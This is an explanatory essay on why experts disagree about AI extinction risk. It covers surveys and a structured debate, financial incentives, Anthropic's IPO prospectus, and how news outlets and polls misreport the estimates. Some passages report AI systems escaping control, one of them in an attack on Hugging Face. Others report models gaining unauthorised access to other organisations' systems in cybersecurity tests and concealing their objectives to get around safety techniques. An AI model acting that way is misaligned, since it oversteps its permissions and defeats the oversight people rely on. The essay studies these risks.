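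The point about China assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If nobody can, coming first only determines whose AI gets out of control. Huang partly agrees. 冷眸 reports him saying that the United States and China need to cooperate on AI safety because unsafe AI on either side would hurt everyone. Supporters of speed can fairly answer that if only one country stopped, the work would pass to others who might take less care. That is a good objection to one country pausing alone, but a much weaker one to a pause that both agree on. The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed a way to notify each other about AI safety, according to BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims*.

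### What the companies' own reports claim

Companies choose their words more carefully in formal safety documents than their executives do in interviews. Those documents mostly address the claim that current models carry little risk, as Anthropic's August risk assessment does. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack describes how a current system escaped control but did not cause a catastrophe.

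The International AI Safety Report supports the claim about present models. According to Axios, AI would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause humanity to lose control. Testers can measure progress on each of these abilities, so people will be able to see if the reassurance is becoming outdated.

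But Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence. The companies come closest to a formal claim that they can control future models in their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models become dangerous. The Next Web reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC the company was the first to publish one for catastrophic risks. In such a framework, a company promises to take precautions but doesn't prove that they will work on a system more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

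The same spokesperson said that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", without saying which would be larger. Dario Amodei's position shows how much the three claims can differ. He has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25% and still runs a company that builds the technology, so he presumably thinks building it is better than leaving it to others. The claim that companies will keep future systems under control comes from Huang, Zuckerberg and LeCun, who make it in interviews and posts, where nobody requires them to set out evidence.

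### Field's survey of 111 experts

Most surveys ask AI experts how large the risk is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why their answers differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

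The respondents first rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements. To write these, Field used the language model Claude to identify the main objections to AI safety in 42 earlier interviews with experts. The table shows seven of these statements, with average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

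| Statement (shortened) | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
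| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that others exaggerate the danger. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and to put more weight on precaution. Many respondents held some beliefs from each cluster.

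The safety researchers and the academics were only about a third of a point apart on self-preservation, but more than a point and a half apart on whether people can always turn a misbehaving AI off. So the safety researchers stood out much more for doubting that people could stop AI than for expecting it to resist. They were also far more inclined to think existing methods can produce AGI, while most other respondents were closer to LeCun's view. But those answers date from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

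The safety researchers' averages are also sensitive to individual answers. Each average is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for instance), which suggests that only seven people in that group rated the statements.

Field also asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk. One respondent said people wrongly think we can turn AIs off if they behave badly. Another said the current approach doesn't lead to general AI. A third thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

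### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field found that many experts did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew such terms were less sceptical. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

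The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Seven safety researchers who know the term and disagree that the risks are overstated could alone produce much of that correlation. The 15% is also only about four people.

A correlation also isn't enough to show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, because someone who thinks a subject is worthless won't bother to learn its terms. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, and people who know the vocabulary of epidemiology are probably more worried about epidemics, though only epidemiology is sound.

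Many respondents also seem to understand "instrumental convergence" without knowing the term. Although 63% were unfamiliar with the term, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea.

Field also ran a direct test. Respondents rated the statements again after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might have expected a larger rise. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued after it, about 22 for each text, so the test would probably have missed a modest effect.

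### A structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its participants far longer to consider the arguments. In 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, asking 22 people who already disagreed about AI risk to read each other's material, debate, and look for the reasons they differed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

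Neither group moved much towards the other. These sceptics had spent many hours on the concerned group's best arguments and still put the risk at about one in 800, which is strong evidence that their view doesn't come from ignorance. The lack of movement is equally strong evidence against the idea that the concerned group had never met a good objection.

Participants in such exercises often stick to their views, even when they can settle a question by experiment, which the AI forecasters could not do. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

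They did look for events that might change their minds. Each participant estimated how likely an event was by 2030, and how high they would put the long-term risk if it happened and if it didn't. The organisers used these answers to calculate how much each event could be expected to narrow the gap between the two groups. One of the events expected to narrow it most was an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. A sandbox escape like the one in July does not amount to such a finding.

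The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, through a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. So the sceptics also saw a serious risk from AI, but they mainly doubted that the worst would happen this century.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the argument that a system with goals would need to stay switched on to achieve them. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future, and expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has. Optimists in industry reason similarly when they appeal to aviation and Y2K.

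### Does self-selection explain concern?

Sceptics suspect that experts on AI risk are worried because only worried people take up the subject. This self-selection probably helps explain the safety leaders' high estimates, and could also explain why Field's safety researchers differed so sharply from the academics.

Self-selection doesn't explain why people who came to the subject late are worried too. Hinton and Bengio made their names by building the technology, and neither chose a career in AI safety because he already feared AI. But LeCun shares their background and disagrees with them, so these three cases don't show what an expert with no prior stake would conclude.

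The debate study can't settle this either, because its organisers chose participants for the views they already held. A fairer test would be to pick machine-learning researchers at random, pay them to spend fifty hours on the best arguments from both sides, and compare their risk estimates with those of colleagues who hadn't. If their estimates rose sharply, unfamiliarity with the arguments would be a good explanation for much of the field's scepticism. If their estimates didn't change, safety researchers' high figures would seem more likely to reflect who chooses to work on safety.

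## How money, careers and reputation affect what people say

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon resigned. Anthropic (2026) had priced them at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who owns 1.3% of the company, had a fortune of about $19.8 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Amodei warns publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. He would lose about $2 billion if his warnings lowered the share price by a tenth, but he might gain as much if they persuaded customers that Claude is uniquely powerful.

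### What people stand to gain

Most people in this debate have reasons to lean both ways.

| Group | Reasons to reassure | Reasons to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | Share price, sales, recruitment, light regulation | An image of powerful products; rules that smaller rivals can't afford |
| Chip makers and investors | Continued spending on AI | Few, unless new rules would hurt a competitor more |
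| Company employees | Pay, shares, good relations with managers | Public attention, standing among safety researchers |
| Safety researchers and non-profits | Access to companies' models and staff | Donations, grants, influence over policy |
| Academics | Company funding, a name as a sceptic | Grants, press coverage |

Far more money depends on reassurance. Financial Express values Amazon's holding in Anthropic at about $159 billion and Google's at $149 billion. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, some of which it must pay regardless of demand. The company also told investors that its success depends largely on building the most capable models. People who have signed such contracts have a strong incentive to believe that they can go ahead safely. Their investors have an incentive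 to want light regulation. *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that some were nervous about a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress next year.

People who warn of catastrophe have less money at stake, but it can still matter a great deal to them. A non-profit that studies AI disasters would struggle to raise money if its donors stopped believing such disasters could happen. Researchers who issue a dire warning when they leave a laboratory also get more interviews than those who leave quietly.

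These incentives can give the public a distorted sample of opinion even if everyone involved is sincere. Donors tend to fund people who already share their fears, and AI companies mostly attract people who are comfortable building AI.

### Is doom a form of marketing?

Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He responded in November 2025 that his concerns are genuine, that people can already verify some of what he says, and that the rest depends on the future. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes a different suspicion, that he wants to slow AI down and shut out competitors. Someone could believe both, but promoting Anthropic and seeking regulation are separate motives, with different evidence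 for each.

Advertising is a reasonable explanation for some of what executives say, because claiming that a product could destroy the world can make it sound worth buying. It doesn't explain the posts by Coxon and Hubinger well. Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A marketing department would be unlikely to tell customers that, especially seven weeks before the company published its share prospectus. The alarm didn't visibly hurt the sale, though. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share and eventually charged $83.

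Coxon also gave up money. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his shares in the company became his to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to his shares within weeks, after Vox reported on its exit agreements. The loss Kokotajlo expected when he refused is the one that matters for judging his sincerity.

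Such agreements also keep some warnings from reaching the public. In an open letter the same year, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems and can't be relied on to share it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports that they asked for better whistleblower protection.

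Some warnings about AI came before there were chatbots to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. However, the same fear later helped OpenAI attract its first donors.

When people give up pay by resigning over AI risk, that is good evidence that they believe what they say and are not inventing the fear. It adds little to the technical case that the risk is real, because people have made far greater sacrifices for mistaken causes.

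The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss. Large companies can often afford rules that would ruin a small one, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would keep today's leaders ahead. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, in which company staff asked the US government to help develop ways to slow the most advanced work, is consistent with that motive. But a general slowdown would also delay the growth that gives the signatories' shares much of their value, so greed seems an unlikely reason for the request.

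The Next Web reports roughly 1,400 signatories. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so even if every signatory had worked there, they would have been about a quarter of its staff. They came from several companies, so they were a smaller share of those companies' combined staff. Roughly 1,400 people is a lot to organise for a publicity stunt, but it doesn't show that most staff agree with them.

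A company also loses less by asking the government to slow everyone down than by slowing down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate the coordination problem, since any of them could simply stop. A company that stopped on its own and lost customers as a result would be much better evidence against the marketing theory than one that called for rules.

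Anthropic has accepted at least one serious commercial cost by refusing to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute was about how people use AI rather than about extinction, but it suggests that the company is willing to act on its safety positions.

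### Drugs, tobacco and oil

Medicine has the best evidence on how money affects what researchers conclude. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions 34% more often than other studies, and reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference, so a careful reader of the methods could easily miss the bias.

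The same figures are also a reason not to dismiss sponsored research altogether. If sponsorship makes a favourable conclusion 1.34 times as likely, about three-quarters of the sponsored studies that favoured the product would probably have favoured it without sponsorship.

Conflicts of interest were a far worse problem in tobacco research. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Industry-linked authors reached this conclusion so often that readers could learn almost nothing from it about whether passive smoking was harmful.

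*Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compares what the oil company wrote for different audiences. About 80% of its internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans, but only 12% of its paid newspaper editorials did.

These cases apply best to AI companies' own safety tests. A company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, as a drug maker does, and outsiders can't easily see what it left out. The comparison is weaker for estimates of extinction risk. Drug makers nearly always want the same answer, whereas an AI company can profit from high estimates as well as low ones. Lundh and colleagues could also compare hundreds of sponsored and independent trials, but there is no large body of neutral extinction estimates to use as a standard, because donors who worry about AI pay for much of the research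 on its dangers.

The oil case suggests a test for the marketing theory. If leaked documents showed AI executives privately dismissing dangers that they describe in public, the theory would be right about them. If the documents showed executives privately fearing dangers that they play down in public, the industry would look more like ExxonMobil. Insider accounts so far point away from private dismissal, since Coxon and Samuel Marks both describe colleagues, including senior ones, as sincerely worried. But both men are alarmed themselves, and neither has published documents.

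### How much a statement should change your mind

Likelihood ratios comparing high risk with low risk can also show how much incentives weaken a statement as evidence. All the inputs in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of calling the risk "manageable" if it is low and an 80% chance if it is high. That statement favours low risk by a ratio of 90 to 80, or about 1.1. Suppose also that an employee has a 0.5% chance of warning the public if the risk is high and a 0.1% chance if it is low. Her warning favours high risk by a ratio of 5, even though she would probably have kept quiet in either case.

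The last column below shows what happens to a reader who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high.

| What the reader learns | Probability if risk is low | Probability if risk is high | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive says "manageable" | 90% | 80% | 1.1 for low risk | 9% |
| One employee, picked in advance, warns | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 for high risk | 36% |
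| At least one of 5,000 employees warns | 99.3% | Over 99.99% | 1.01 for high risk | 10% |

The employee's warning has a ratio of 5 only if the reader picked her before knowing what she would say. In practice, people hear of an employee because she has warned. Among 5,000 employees who decide independently, each with a probability p of warning, the chance of at least one warning is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰.

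That is 99.3% when p is 0.1% and almost exactly 100% when p is 0.5%, so news that somebody at an AI company has issued a dire warning should hardly change anyone's mind.

The number of warnings is much more informative. With these inputs, a reader should expect about 25 if the risk is high and five if it is low. Twenty warnings would favour high risk by about 200,000 to 1. That ratio assumes that employees decide independently, which is unrealistic. Colleagues read each other's posts, and it is easier to speak out once someone else has. Suppose that one resignation makes the news and 1% of the staff then support it publicly, whether the risk is high or low. Fifty people would speak out, but their number would not be evidence about the danger.

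Incentives can also make a warning uninformative. If the head of a company with a reputation for caution would warn with a probability of 0.9 when the risk is high and 0.8 when it is low, the ratio is again only about 1.1. Statements reveal more when they go against the speaker's interests. The executive in the example, who usually says "manageable", would decline to say so with a probability of 0.2 when the risk is high and 0.1 when it is low, which gives a ratio of 2.

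A motive to say something brings the statement's likelihood ratio closer to 1, and a statement with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way. The executive's claim that the risk is "manageable" would be evidence of danger only if he were *more* likely to make it when the risk is high. Readers who treat every reassurance from Jensen Huang as a sign of trouble are mistaking a motive for evidence of the opposite, as are those who treat Hubinger's salary as proof that the risk is low.

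Huang's argument that engineers can test and contain AI systems also has to be judged on its merits, and anybody can examine it without knowing how many Nvidia shares he owns. A roofer who says that your roof leaks hopes to sell you a repair, but you can climb into the attic and look. Nobody can yet check claims about superintelligence that directly, so readers have to rely more on trust, and the speakers' motives matter more than they would in a subject with better evidence.

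### Palisade's interviews

Palisade Research published filmed interviews with laboratory staff after Coxon resigned, and says it broadly agrees with him. According to SMARTmania, Palisade recorded 22 interviews and has released 12 so far.

Applied to those twelve, the model strangely favours low risk by about 2 to 1. Twelve independent warnings would multiply the odds of high risk by 5¹², or about 244 million. But each of the other 4,988 employees is slightly more likely to stay silent if the risk is low (99.9% against 99.5%), and together their silence would multiply the odds of low risk by about 490 million.

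That conclusion would be absurd, because twelve is the number of films Palisade released, not the number of employees who are worried. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative. If it had released twice as many films, the danger from AI would be the same. To learn anything from the number, a reader would have to know how many people Palisade asked, how many refused and why, and what the ten people in the unreleased interviews said.

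The interviews are more useful taken individually. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind addresses the marketing suspicion. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes her as telling viewers that they should absolutely distrust what she says, because the laboratory pays her. Her frankness is welcome, but it doesn't tell viewers how to correct for her salary. They should take her more seriously if it encourages her to play down the danger, and less seriously if it rewards her for making the technology sound powerful.

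Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, says that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks. That belief allows him to keep a good job, so his interests could distort it. Those interests are less likely to have inflated his estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction, since a lower figure would make staying easier to justify.

Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in Palisade's series, left the company because he thought AI needed real government oversight. By 2025 he had become Palisade's executive director, so one of the twelve people in the series leads the organisation behind it. His views may be well founded, but they aren't independent support for Palisade's position.

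### What companies say when investors can sue

Executives are unlikely to be sued for sounding too optimistic about extinction risk in an interview. But under US law, investors can sue a company, its directors and the banks that sell its shares if the share prospectus contains an important falsehood or omits something important. The State of AI argued in September that talking about existential risk had had little downside for Anthropic and had helped it stand out from its rivals, but that the coming prospectus would change that.

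In its IPO filing, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that the company acknowledged this concern among its own staff. The whole filing is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

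So Anthropic also gives warnings where they can hurt the company. But legal pressure favors disclosure, because investors sue over dangers that a company left out and seldom over dangers that it overstated. Once Hubinger had said publicly that he put the probability of extinction above 10%, Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the subject in the prospectus even if every director thought the risk was tiny. If the probability that they would include it is 0.99 when the directors are worried and 0.95 when they are not (again, illustrative figures), the ratio is 1.04.

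The lawyers can't be the whole explanation, because other companies face the same law. SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, has put his own p(doom) at about 20%, went public in June. The risk section of its filing took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in a filing.

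Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid, while thezvi thinks it plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. They are using different standards. The prospectus is alarming compared with Meta's but mild compared with Hubinger's posts.

Legal liability adds the most credibility to a company's statements about the past. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investigators could check both statements against the company's records, and investors could sue if they were false. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives,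 and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. This admission could deter people from buying the shares Anthropic is selling, and it is more specific than a general warning about risks to humanity.

A prospectus, however, deals only with investors' losses. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's filing contains little about the risks to the rest of the public. Anthropic often ends a warning by noting that the event could harm its business, which is the part that matters under securities law.

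Investors could pay $83 for an Anthropic share without thinking that the risk of extinction from AI is low, so we can't infer their view of the risk from the price. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. An investor who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would have little financial reason to avoid the shares, because money in any other investment would be just as useless to her if it happened.

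OpenAI has not yet put its views in a comparable public document. It filed a draft prospectus in June, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the filing was confidential, and the company does not plan to go public until next year. The list of risks in its public prospectus will probably be long whatever its directors believe. A plain statement that OpenAI knows how to control a superintelligence would be more revealing, because investors could sue over it after the first serious failure, if they survived.

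## How the estimates are reported and how the public takes them

Few people will read Anthropic's 335-page prospectus or the AI Impacts papers. Most learn what experts think about AI from the news, and reporters can change the meaning of an estimate without changing the number. The main result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey was that the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances will cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Within days, news outlets had published several incompatible versions of that result.

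### The 5% median in the news

IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5% an "average estimate". IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) mistakenly called it the mean, even though it also quoted the researchers as saying that at least 41% of respondents gave a chance above 10%. Those answers alone would add more than four percentage points to the mean, so the mean could be 5% only if nearly everyone else answered close to zero and hardly anyone went far above 10%.

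Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* suggests that the researchers agreed on a figure. The article describes a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the general question behind that figure also covered disempowerment and didn't mention loss of control. AI Impacts asked other researchers about a disaster caused by human inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Gizmodo therefore combined the number from one question with the cause from another. It did print the researchers' warning that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

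Other outlets wrote that almost 58% of the researchers had put the risk at 5%. The claim appears in a *New Scientist* article that the technology news site OODA Loop excerpts, and versions of it appear in Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) and FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024). The 58% appears to be the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% *or greater* chance. Since 38% gave that outcome a 10% or greater chance, only about 20% can have put it near 5%.

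The two headlines also give opposite impressions of the same number. "Only a 5% chance" is reassuring, while "at least a 5% chance" turns the middle answer into a minimum, although about four in ten researchers had gone lower. Whether 5% is a small chance depends on the outcome, since it would be low for rain but appalling for a plane crash.

The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reports that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance, but the correct figure is 58%. The 48% probably comes from a separate finding in the study, that 48% of the optimists (the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The Independent seems to have applied a result for two-thirds of the sample to all of it.

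The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) came closest to reporting the survey accurately. It reported that most respondents put the chance of extinction at 5% or greater, and made clear that their answers assumed somebody builds AI smarter than humans, which was a condition of the question.

The 5% in these headlines is an estimated probability of disaster, but readers can also easily misremember it as the share of researchers who think a disaster is at all likely. The 3% in University College London's survey, by contrast, is a share of researchers. Between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts respondents, depending on the question, gave disaster at least a 10% chance.

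Katja Grace, who led the survey, told *New Scientist* that the general belief that the risk isn't tiny matters much more than the exact percentage. The philosopher Émile Torres replied in the same article that such surveys have a poor record of forecasting AI. The percentage fits in a headline more easily than either comment.

### A vote share that became a probability

People other than journalists also make these mistakes. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its AI panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The average for a "slow" scenario, in which AI is useful but not transformative, was 28%.

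The institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest will choose another scenario. She answers 23%, though she sees no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid". Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The average share he expects is also 23%, so he gives the same answer despite having very different beliefs about the future.

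Election forecasters keep these two quantities apart, since a candidate they expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. A reader made this comparison in November 2025, titotal agreed with him, and the institute corrected its report. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to find the world closest to the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate but much harder to repeat in conversation. An automatically generated summary beneath the institute's announcement still contains the phrase "23% chance".

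The original wording was also faulty because a world can match the rapid scenario better than the alternatives without containing everything in it. Even a true probability that "rapid" is the best match would not be the probability that AI does all those things by 2030.

### September 2026

A good report of Evan Hubinger's estimate needs to include the event (the death of all humans), the time span (ten years), his caveats (that he was speaking for himself and about future systems) and the view of someone who disagrees. Quoting his post, as CBS News did, was usually enough to get the event and the time span right. Financial Express added that Anthropic had not adopted his figure. Most errors appeared when writers paraphrased the estimate.

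Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ten-year figure correctly but a few lines later describes it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030, so the paraphrase more than doubles the forecast. Shendruk's argument that these numbers are hunches expressed as percentages doesn't depend on the date, but her paraphrase makes a figure she distrusts more alarming. Her table of well-known people's p(doom) gives no event or time span for any individual.

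*Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian report, leaves out the ten-year period that Hubinger's estimate covers. It quotes Didier Coeurnelle of the campaign group PauseAI, who said that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding in flight. His comparison sets a risk spread over ten years against a flight, which usually lasts a few hours. The report does include disagreement from Jensen Huang, the former White House adviser David Sacks, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. Omitting the ten-year period is the same kind of mistake as the Los Angeles Times summary that shortened it and the headline that turned Paul Christiano's warning about loss of control into one about extinction.

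In October 2025, The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gave Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades and immediately added that experts disagree. It then asked five of them. Three said that AI poses no existential risk, and a note disclosed that one of the five had worked on a project with OpenAI funding. The answers of five people picked by an editor don't show what experts in general think, but readers could see each expert's reasons.

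### What people say about extinction

Opinion polls about AI destroying humanity have produced figures from 27% to 73% within a year. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the American results of a six-country poll that Politico commissioned from the firm Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared later the same month.

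| Poll | Date | Sample | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Americans | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
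| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The wording could explain much of the difference. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Politico that the risk is moderate, and The Argument that extinction isn't likely. None of these polls asked for a number, so we can't tell whether the public's estimate is above or below the researchers' 10%. The "1 in X" experiment suggests that many people have no settled number.

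The 17% who told Politico that destruction is "almost certain" are harder to explain, because very few AI researchers would say that. The average across the six countries was 12%. Some respondents may have picked the most dramatic option without much thought, a common problem in online polls, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

Headlines simplified these results, as they had the AI Impacts survey. Android Central's headline says that most Americans think AI *will* destroy humanity, though the 53% includes everyone who found it "somewhat likely". In the same poll, 60% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would help solve problems like curing cancer, so at least 13% of respondents must have thought both outcomes at least somewhat likely. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers the Politico poll, in which the majority depends on the 26% who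 called the risk moderate, and people aren't usually terrified of moderate risks. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) was more careful and noted that public belief in a claim doesn't make it true.

These polls can't show whether the September warnings caused the high figures. Politico's interviews began five days after Jacob Coxon resigned, but The Argument's lower figure, from before the summer, came from a different question, and measuring a change requires the same question both times. Quinnipiac did ask the same question in March and September. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, despite the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. That question is about daily life rather than survival, so it shows only that people's general view of AI hadn't shifted much.

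Concern about extinction also seems to rank low among people's political priorities. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. Jain's headline describes this as not caring. It might also mean that people feel they can do nothing about extinction, or that it seems distant compared with immediate concerns such as rent. AI researchers similarly acknowledge some risks when asked that they don't raise themselves.

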